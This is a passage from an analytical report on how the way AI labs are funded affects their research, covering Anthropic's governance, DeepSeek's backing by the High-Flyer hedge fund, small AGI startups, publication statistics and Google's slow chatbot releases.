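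*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges affect who receives the profits but not how the company earns them. They could strengthen the case for growth, since the donations would be larger if the company were more valuable.

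### Who could resist shareholders or customers

Anthropic's stated purpose has changed little since it was founded. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 incorporation papers referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions to humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can put this purpose ahead of some profit, for example by rejecting a high offer from a buyer it distrusts. But Delaware law lets the directors decide how to balance the two, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not customers or the public, can sue over that decision.

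Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control, according to Ortutay. The trust can therefore replace three directors by itself, one short of a majority. The founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes in shareholder elections. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

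Outside shareholders could not vote to make Anthropic cut its safety work if the founders objected, but they could sell their shares, which would make it harder to raise money and reduce the value of employees' pay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal status might make some investors value it less. In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected the day before, so any such discount was too small to spoil demand. Investors may have expected the founders to keep choosing growth.

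None of these arrangements stops customers from leaving when a rival offers a better model. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor whom Ortutay interviewed, asked whether developers would reconsider their restrictions if they lost business to Chinese models that answer almost anything. The founders could keep the restrictions, but they would then have to cut costs or raise more capital.

### Do better models sell?

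Defenders of selling models say it brings commercial and scientific aims together. Xerox earned money from a discovery only if the discovery suited its copier business. Researchers at Anthropic do not have to persuade another division to use a discovery that makes Claude more capable, because it can go directly into the product.

Businesses compare models closely enough for a developer to worry about falling behind. Anthropic's recent sales are partial evidence of this. Its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks one reason was that its models were, for a time, less impressive relative to its rivals'. Price cuts and a possible summer lull in demand may also have contributed.

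Customers judge a model by how well it does their work. Companies buy models that code well, finish long tasks reliably and cost less. Coding is especially attractive to model developers because a computer can run the code and check whether it works, which makes training easier. A research method that improves models in these ways soon pays for itself. Customers have much less reason to buy models based on an approach that performs worse than today's for several years before overtaking them.

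Some researchers have left OpenAI to pursue research that was hard to do there. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had worked on its reasoning models, gave this reason when he announced his departure in January 2026. The Financial Times reported soon afterwards that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still took most of the company's compute and investment. Estimates that final training runs use only a small part of OpenAI's research compute are consistent with his reply, but they don't show how much freedom researchers have, because the rest could go to exploratory work aimed at the next ChatGPT.

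Research that might embarrass the company is another weak point. According to WIRED, the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 and told colleagues that his team faced a conflict between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. An OpenAI executive responded that a company that releases AI should build solutions to the technology's problems as well as publish research on them. Anthropic also sells models, yet Amodei has repeatedly warned publicly that they could eliminate many office jobs. Selling models evidently does not prevent a company from discussing their harms, though it may make the discussion less comfortable.

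### Revenue or outside capital

The need for outside capital has shaped OpenAI's structure more than customers have. It led the company to adopt a capped-profit structure in 2019, contributed to the launch of its first paid product in 2020, and led it to remove the profit cap in 2025. Customers have had more influence on daily work, especially since ChatGPT's release. These influences are hard to separate because investors judge OpenAI partly by its growth in users and sales.

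Anthropic has relied much more on its revenue than OpenAI has. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up about $10 billion since its founding. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was slightly larger. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure measures cash and OpenAI's excludes pay in shares, but it helps explain why OpenAI would suffer more if investors were cautious.

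Anthropic has still had to weigh its principles against its need for capital. In a July 2025 message to staff that WIRED published, Amodei explained why the company would seek money from Gulf states, although doing so would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that he was not thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly at the time, but not quickly enough to pay for the compute it wanted.

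## Histories of laboratories paid for by a trading fund or one small product

A founder who doesn't want a large owner or to sell a general model can try to fund the research from a narrow application. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek this way from its profits for about three years, and DeepSeek became one of the best-known AI laboratories in the world. Several small software companies had tried something similar earlier, but in most of them work on the product displaced the research.

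### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng and two former classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008 and set up High-Flyer in 2015. The next year they started using machine learning to choose trades, and by 2021 the fund managed more than 90 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*.

High-Flyer had about 100 graphics chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2021, before American export controls cut off the supply, it invested 1 billion yuan in a computer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In an interview with 于 (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang put the purchases down to curiosity about what AI could do. For investing alone, he said, "just a few cards would be enough". People often say instead that High-Flyer bought the chips for trading and later found another use for them. It did use machine learning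 to trade, so the chips may have been more useful to the fund than Liang suggested, but few companies with impatient shareholders could have bought so many out of curiosity.

Liang's fund, High-Flyer, was doing badly while he prepared DeepSeek. After record losses at some of its funds in late 2021, it told investors, "We feel deeply guilty," and stopped accepting new money. Its assets later fell to around 60 billion yuan. The oil companies in Lamont's study cut their other divisions when their main business suffered, but Liang went ahead with DeepSeek. He controlled the fund, and it had already paid for the most expensive equipment.

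Trading income is very uneven. High-Flyer's funds gained 56.6% on average in 2025, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) quotes an investment director's estimate that these gains could have earned the firm more than $700 million. The estimate assumes that High-Flyer charges 1% of the money it manages and 20% of the gains. On those terms, a year without gains would bring in only about $100 million from the 70 billion yuan it then managed. Hedgeweek's *DeepSeek seeks new capital* reports that eight of High-Flyer's nine products lost money in July 2026, when a fall in AI shares upset its trading strategies. A fund exposed to AI shares is an awkward backer for an AI laboratory, because its income may drop just when other investors lose interest.

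### What Liang wanted to avoid

Liang looked for outside investors in 2023. He told 于 that venture capital firms wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes, so a company that put research first would struggle to get their money. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from its research budget instead. DeepSeek's independence was therefore partly a choice and partly a result of investors' terms.

A year later he had no plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the real obstacle was the ban on advanced chips. He planned for DeepSeek to work on the underlying models and leave applications to other companies. The Information reports that DeepSeek later turned down several offers from venture capital firms and technology companies.

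DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, is an example of what its researchers did with this freedom. One young researcher, out of personal interest, thought of a new design for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. The design cut the memory needed to 5–13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek lowered its prices accordingly, and larger Chinese companies then lowered theirs.

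A shortage of chips also encouraged this work. Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, so any method that saved compute was valuable to him. The shortage may be why DeepSeek chose this idea. It may have been able to spend months on it, despite the uncertainty, because it did not have to satisfy customers.

Notes from a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors in 2026 leaked that July, but Liang has not confirmed them. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said managers try to limit required tasks to half of employees' working time and let researchers spend the rest on their own projects if compute is available. DeepSeek had deliberately left many of its products unimproved and in 2025 had considered closing its consumer products altogether, which a company that depended on ChatGPT-style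 subscriptions could hardly have considered.

Liang's remarks at the same meeting suggest that DeepSeek had less freedom than this implies. In The Lowdown's version, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he said that half of the core researchers were labelling data because DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelling as its American rivals. In another answer, he said that time was a bigger obstacle than money. Either way, some of the company's best researchers were doing work that a richer laboratory might have paid others to do.

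### The turn to investors and sales

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, argues that DeepSeek did not really need the money because High-Flyer could have paid for years of research. Some reports suggest that it needed a way to keep its staff, since rivals were offering researchers shares in companies with high valuations. A laboratory without outside investors has no market price for its shares, which makes it harder to compete with such offers.

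DeepSeek's second funding round makes Gordon's argument hard to accept. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from 31 investors, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), which draws on company records and press accounts. That is more than 20 times High-Flyer's estimated revenue in 2025, an excellent year for the fund. DeepSeek planned to spend the money on training, computing capacity and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). It doubled its target during the round because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted protection against an AI bubble, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

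Liang has given up very little control. Commercial investors in the first round accepted no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. A state AI fund did get votes, but it supplied only about 2% of the money. Investors in the second round have no votes, not even the state-owned ones that provided 27% of the money. In July Liang suspended the talks, partly out of frustration that his remarks had leaked (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Suspending a round would probably be riskier for OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover much larger losses.

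These terms protect Liang from the investors he avoided in 2023, but perhaps only for a while. DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, possibly in the second quarter of 2027. Public shareholders can sell whenever they lose patience, and if their selling lowers the share price, DeepSeek would find it harder to keep researchers who own shares.

DeepSeek's revenue is also growing. It reached about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the total for 2025, though the company still made a net loss, according to The Information's *Recent Articles about Deepseek*. That revenue is less than 1% of what it raised in June. Access to its models had a gross margin of 82.9%, according to a report cited in The Standard's *DeepSeek’s first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says*, which leaves much of each sale available for research.

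In the leaked transcript, Liang rejected a comparison with Bell Labs because DeepSeek had to earn money. He said sales to businesses mattered because "we may have to live off it later". He also wanted to build a coding agent before more specialised products. Anthropic has done best in the coding market, so customers may soon influence DeepSeek's work much as they influence Anthropic's. For now, Liang says he wants each model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own researchers, who can then build the next one faster.

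### Four small companies

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues founded Webmind in New York in the late 1990s to build a general thinking system out of many interacting programs. To earn money, the company developed software for predicting financial markets and for sorting text into categories. It grew to more than a hundred people but never completed the general system, and it closed in 2001, when investors stopped funding technology start-ups. Some of the staff continued with a new design called Novamente and supported themselves with contract work in areas such as biological data. Goertzel still had to divide his time between general research and paid work.

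Peter Voss started a company in California in 2001 to work on general intelligence, and spent several years on prototypes. Toward the end of the decade he turned the technology into SmartAction, which sold automated telephone agents to call centres. SmartAction lasted as a business but did not go on to fund general research, and Voss returned to that research only by leaving and starting another company.

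Vicarious began in 2010 with money from investors, who later included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Its researchers studied how the brain recognises objects and built a program that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. The company then turned to robots for packing and assembly. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in. Some of the researchers, including the co-founder Dileep George, joined DeepMind, where part of the general research continued with money from Alphabet's search business.

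Jeff Hawkins, who had made his fortune from Palm's hand-held computers, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to study the brain's cortex and build software on the same principles. Its product, Grok, looked for unusual behaviour in computer servers. In 2015 Numenta licensed Grok to another company so that it could concentrate on its theory of the cortex. It could afford this because Hawkins was willing to fund the research himself.

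### How a product absorbs the research

The trouble usually starts with engineering that the general system does not need. A call centre, for example, needs software that connects to its telephone system, recognises its customers' account numbers and passes difficult calls to a person. A general system might one day do all of this, but for now someone has to write the code for those connections, and a simple specialised program is often more reliable. Engineers who improve the product therefore learn less and less about general intelligence.

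Customers also impose deadlines, because a customer's failed telephone line has to be repaired the same day, while a failed experiment can be repeated next month. The people who understand the system well enough to repair it are often the most capable, so they are the first to be taken off research.

The profit may still be too small. Suppose a company has 20 employees who cost $200,000 each. Twelve work on a product that brings in $3 million a year, and eight do research. After paying the twelve, the company has $600,000 left, enough for three researchers. Investors must pay for the other five and for any computers. They will probably ask for faster growth, and the quickest way to provide it is to move researchers to the product. If each new customer needs special work, higher sales will also require more engineers, so the profit will grow slowly.

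Large companies also face pressure to move researchers onto products. Google, for example, moved researchers onto Gemini. But a large company can assign hundreds of people to a product and still leave others to their research, whereas a company of 20 may have only one person who understands a particular part of the system.

### Why the fund did better

High-Flyer had a large, profitable trading business before it opened a general laboratory, while Webmind was trying to build the business and the general system at the same time. Both companies worked on market prediction, so the choice of application does not explain why High-Flyer succeeded.

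A trading fund can also grow without much extra labour. At a fee of 1%, a fund earns 70 million yuan a year when it manages 7 billion and 700 million when it manages 70 billion, and it can use much of the same software for both. A call-centre company, by contrast, needs new engineering for many of its new customers. The fund's growth still has limits, because large trades move prices against it. Its investors want good returns and can withdraw their money, but they have no reason to tell DeepSeek's researchers what to build.

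High-Flyer could share chips with DeepSeek and lend it engineers in its early months without making it work on trading. Liang said the models had no direct connection with finance. Tesla's AI researchers, by contrast, worked mostly on what its cars needed. A business that earns a lot and needs little from the laboratory seems to leave researchers the most freedom, but such businesses are rare. DeepSeek is also a single case, which people noticed because it succeeded. Founders whose funds lose money can't go on to open a laboratory, and most successful traders have never tried to.

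The small companies may have failed mainly because their technical methods did not work well enough. None of them built its general system by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of text, the approach that led to today's general models. Webmind could not have done this in 2001 with the computers it had. Goertzel's group replaced its design partly because the old one used computers inefficiently, a fault that more profitable products would not have corrected. DeepSeek began in 2023, after OpenAI had shown what large language models could do, and Liang said a basic copy would take only a few training runs based on published papers and code.

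Numenta is the most useful comparison, because it had a patient founder's money and gave its product away to concentrate on research. It has published influential ideas about the brain but has not produced a leading general model. Vicarious raised well over $100 million from investors but still turned to robots. Freedom from the demands of a product was evidently not enough for either company. High-Flyer's money would probably not have saved Webmind, but without that money DeepSeek could not have bought the chips its approach required.

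## Counts of what industry laboratories study and publish

Histories of AI laboratories rely on the projects that people remember, whereas counts of papers cover thousands of projects, most of them little known outside the field, and can apply the same rules to every laboratory. Researchers have mainly used these counts to compare companies with universities. The counts also provide some evidence about companies with different sources of funding, but they are poorly suited to that purpose.

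### Range of subjects

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, asked whether companies study fewer subjects than universities. They started with 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for papers that may not have been through peer review. They picked out the papers about AI, matched the authors to their employers and used a program to group words that often occur together into more than 550 topics. They then measured diversity in several ways. One of them is, in essence,

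D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the work on two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the topics, and the sum covers every pair. Topics that often appear in the same papers are close together. A laboratory that divides its work equally between translation and speech recognition, which are 0.2 apart, scores 0.05. If it replaced speech recognition with protein structure, which is 0.8 from translation, its score would rise to 0.20. If the protein work then shrank to a tenth of the total, the score would fall to 0.07.

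Klinger and colleagues compared equal-sized random samples of 1,000 papers with and without a company author, because a larger collection usually covers more topics. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, product recommendations, chips and deep learning (the method behind today's general models). Universities wrote relatively more about medical scans, health care, law, ethics and methods outside deep learning. Companies also specialised in a safety-related topic, adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

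The result is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each published. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of the analysis, but only five of those estimates were statistically significant. The narrowest organisations included Google, Microsoft, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The four universities have no advertising business, so something other than an owner's products must explain part of the pattern. However, they work closely with companies, and 60% of company papers also had an author from a university or other educational institution.

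A narrow range is not necessarily a fault. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the variety in university research may come from habit, or from a lack of the equipment and skills that newer methods need. The companies' concentration on deep learning looks like a good choice in hindsight, although nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money.

### Industry's share of the field

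MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises a 2023 *Science* article in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argue that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers used in AI research. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

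Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to universities working alone. But companies produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, and their number of papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That count puts joint papers with universities in a separate category, so the fall may exaggerate how far companies have withdrawn from publishing. Google alone had authors on seven of the 100 papers in 2024, so at least one of those was a joint paper.

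The earlier figure, 38%, counts any paper with an industry author at a few leading conferences, while the later one, 11.5%, covers all AI publications, so the difference between them is not a decline. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) counts by funding instead, and puts the industry-funded share of papers at top conferences at 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

Even if companies' share of papers has really fallen, they may not be publishing less. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A company that doubled its output over that decade would have lost four-fifths of its share.

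Missing information about authors' employers also distorts these counts. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compares the number of joint papers by academic and industry authors with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. The ratio was typically between 0.23 and 0.37, but it rose to between 0.33 and 0.47 after the researchers reassigned papers whose authors' affiliations had been unknown. Stanford HAI leaves papers with unknown affiliations out of its figures for industry and universities, so the 11.5% could be too high or too low.

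### Papers on safety and reliability

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They searched a public database, OpenAlex, for terms such as "language model" and added papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, which gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "privacy" and "risk", and used a language model to discard papers that were not about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. An OpenAI language model sorted each of these into one of eight categories, also from the title and abstract.

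Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among those institutions. If two of a paper's ten authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for a fifth of the paper. Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. About a sixth of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with an eighth of the universities'.

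The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Universities paid much more attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched for eight areas of risk that arise once people use a model, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They found that 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' mentioned any of them. The researchers conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems, partly for commercial reasons and partly because many people in the field care more about human extinction.

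Universities did only slightly better, perhaps because companies keep the records of how people use their models. Of every 1,000 company papers, about five were on misinformation, compared with 15 of every 1,000 university papers. Companies published more on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, with about 16 papers per 1,000 to the universities' eight. This fits Trout's point that customers push companies mainly to prevent harms that the customers themselves suffer, but the numbers are small, with 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation.

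The 4% also depends heavily on the search terms. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the count could miss a paper about patients or diagnosis. Strauss and colleagues also had two language models review the papers on testing, and the models classified roughly 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with deployed systems. The share was about the same for companies and universities. The gap in research on deployed systems is probably real, but smaller than the 4% suggests.

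The definition of alignment in this study is broad enough to include making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper on making a chatbot more useful to customers can count as safety research.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a narrower definition and found 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by hand, with a language model as a check. Improving the use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, for 24%. Only 1% were about building deliberately flawed models to study deception, and none were mainly about the risks of several AI systems interacting.

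Delaney and colleagues then asked which of this work a company would have reason to do anyway. Human feedback is unsurprisingly a popular subject, because it makes a model more useful and less likely to embarrass the company. They did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study interacting systems or deliberately flawed models, and thought that governments, charities or universities might have to fund that research. They did not consider the values of the companies' leaders and staff, which may lead a laboratory to do unprofitable safety research.

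Small counts are also easy to get wrong. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because an error in their code had excluded relevant papers. Paper counts don't measure spending either, since a short analysis of old data counts the same as an experiment that used thousands of chips for a month.

### What companies hold back

Klinger and colleagues mention three reasons for companies to publish: they want to attract researchers, they benefit when methods that work well with their own data and equipment spread, and the largest technology companies did not compete directly in many markets. ChatGPT weakened the last reason and gave Google the same motive for secrecy that Arora and Belenzon saw in the earlier decline of corporate science.

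The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*, the new policy delayed some papers by six months and required several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said the laboratory had held back work that showed Google's models doing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the published papers would give too favourable a view of both companies' models.

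ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics. ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger with Google Brain and says that teams working on Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams. Some of the fall in publication could therefore come from what researchers now work on rather than from any rule. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that Gemini was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted academics to the laboratory.

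The paper counts give this account some support. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The three universities had no chatbot to protect, so part of the decline may reflect a database that was slow to add recent papers. Only the extra fall at Google DeepMind is evidence that it published less because of its policy or its work on Gemini.

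Google also restricted research before ChatGPT. Klinger and colleagues describe its opposition to a paper on the dangers of large language models. They say the dispute led Google to dismiss two leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Google said Gebru had resigned. The dispute was about criticism of a technology that mattered to Google's products, not about a secret that a rival could use.

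Companies that sell models have also held back their methods. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 omitted the model's size, training data and computing hardware, citing competition and safety as the reasons. Anthropic wrote the same month, in its Core Views on AI Safety, that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. This policy makes safety a larger share of its published work than of its research as a whole. Anthropic's stated reason may be sincere, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping this research secret.

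Meta published a long technical account of its Llama 3 models in 2024, which fits its policy of open weights at the time. In 2025, DeepSeek described in *Nature* how it trained R1. Both companies had other income to pay for their research at the time, but so did Google, which had become more secretive. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies in general as withholding research that they might once have shared.

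Published papers have meanwhile become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that 69% of experimental papers at the five conferences provided their code in 2024, up from 13% in 2014. This measure leaves out laboratories that stop publishing, so it can rise even while the most important work goes unpublished. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

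### Comparing laboratories by source of funding

None of these studies groups companies by how they pay for their research, but the figures from Strauss and colleagues allow a rough comparison, with credit for joint papers divided as before.

| Company | Main source of money for AI research | Papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Owner's other business | 969 | 72 |
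| Microsoft | Owner's other business | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | Owner's other business | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | Selling models and raising capital | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | Selling models and raising capital | 62 | 131 |

Google DeepMind alone wrote 63% of the companies' papers, and the three companies with another business together wrote 92%. Findings about "corporate" research in this sample therefore mostly describe parent-funded research, especially Google's.

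The three companies published 11 times as many papers as OpenAI and Anthropic together. An owner's money might make a laboratory more open, but Google and Microsoft also had far more researchers, and Anthropic did not exist for the first year of the period. OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers received about three times as many citations on average, possibly because the two companies published only their most important results or because their famous products drew attention to their papers.

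The counting rules also differed between companies. Strauss and colleagues counted all research on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, including blog posts, as work on generative AI. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's total is certainly too low. OpenAI's citation count is also too low, because the database apparently missed its paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

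The evidence suggests that laboratories funded by another product were once more open than those selling their models, but that the difference has since narrowed. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha reported in Sifted. All three laboratories had rich owners. Stanford HAI now lists Google with OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Google still had its advertising income, so competition probably explains its change better than funding does.

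There is almost no evidence on whether companies that fund their research by selling models have narrower research interests than companies with large owners. Klinger and colleagues found that some companies with large owners had narrow interests, but their data end in August 2020, two months after OpenAI first opened access to a model and before Anthropic existed.

Comparisons of companies by safety topic rest on few papers. Delaney and colleagues divide 80 papers among three companies and 11 topics, an average of fewer than three per group. In the larger sample, Google DeepMind stands out for work on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues connect with its need to offer AI through a secure cloud service. But their chart omits any category in which an institution had fewer than ten papers, and a company with only 62 papers can easily fall below that in most categories.

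A better study would collect papers from every laboratory's website and from the same databases, and divide each laboratory's total by its number of researchers. People who did not know which laboratory a paper came from would check its topic. The study would measure breadth using samples of equal size from each laboratory, as Klinger and colleagues did. It would also include DeepSeek, which neither study of safety papers covers, and compare its work before and after it took outside money in 2026.

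Researchers who change employers could provide the most useful evidence. Several have moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI or Anthropic. A study could compare the subjects they published on before and after the move with those of similar colleagues who stayed. This would separate a laboratory's influence from its researchers' own lasting interests, although some people move because they already want to work on something else. It would also miss anyone whose new employer does not let them publish.

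## Release records

If companies that fund AI research from another business release their models later than companies that sell models, the difference should appear in the time between finishing a model and releasing it to the public. Outsiders often don't know when a model was finished, because developers keep improving it after they could have released it. Safety tests, technical trouble, a shortage of chips or a wish to protect existing income can also cause a long wait, so the reasons people gave for the delay matter as much as the dates.

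### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google first described the chatbot, Meena, in a January 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it at least to a limited group, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, the product manager at the time, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

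Noam Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played recordings of it answering questions as if it were Pluto and a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Google allowed experiments but no public demonstration. Pichai asked both to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and hired them back, and Shazeer later helped lead Gemini.

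Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it dismissed that year after he claimed the chatbot was sentient. Lemoine said Google dropped the plan because of the controversy his claims were causing inside the company. In May, Google did announce AI Test Kitchen, an app that let a small number of people try LaMDA. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost three years after the Meena paper, Google still had not released a chatbot to the general public.

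### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's review council for advanced technology met less than two weeks after the launch. Pichai declared the "code red" and brought back the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review the company's plans. A New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald describes an internal presentation that listed more than 20 products for 2023. Google's priorities for a version of search with chatbot features were accuracy, safety and keeping out misinformation. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb such problems rather than prevent them. The Times also reported that Google planned faster safety reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

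Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement.

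Google was much slower to change search itself. In October 2023 people still had to opt in to its AI-written search answers, which it offered in only three countries. It launched them as a standard feature, AI Overviews, in May 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. This difference fits the view that Google was protecting its income, since search carried the advertising, but it also fits Google's explanation that people expect search results to be accurate.

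### Caution or search income

Google's executives have blamed the early delay on the chatbot's faults. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of search, testified in October 2023 that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because it gave false and offensive answers. The US Department of Justice, which was suing Google over its search monopoly, argued that Google had held the technology back to protect that monopoly. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, point out that the department needed to show harm to consumers, and that delayed innovation was one way to do it. Google also had an obvious interest in appearing cautious.

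The department's main evidence was how quickly Google launched its AI tools once Microsoft began to compete. That speed suggests that Google could have released a chatbot earlier, but it doesn't explain why Google didn't. ChatGPT may have made a release less risky for Google's reputation, because millions of people had by then seen a chatbot invent facts and were still using it. A company that had held back a chatbot only to protect its reputation could therefore have released one just as quickly.

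The Wall Street Journal's sources said executives feared that public demonstrations could damage both Google's reputation and its search advertising. These fears reflect two different motives, though people often cite them as proof that Google was protecting its income. A chatbot that embarrassed Google might make people trust its search results less, which gives a company with a valuable brand a reason to take care. The risk to advertising is the replacement effect, since people might search less and click on fewer advertisements if the chatbot worked well.

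Most of the first-hand accounts are about bad chatbots. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that it was "super important we get this right", according to CNBC reporting quoted by Gizmodo. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that Brin said three years later that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". He also admitted that Google had invested too little and had not taken the technology seriously enough. This is more credible than most of the testimony because it makes Google look bad.

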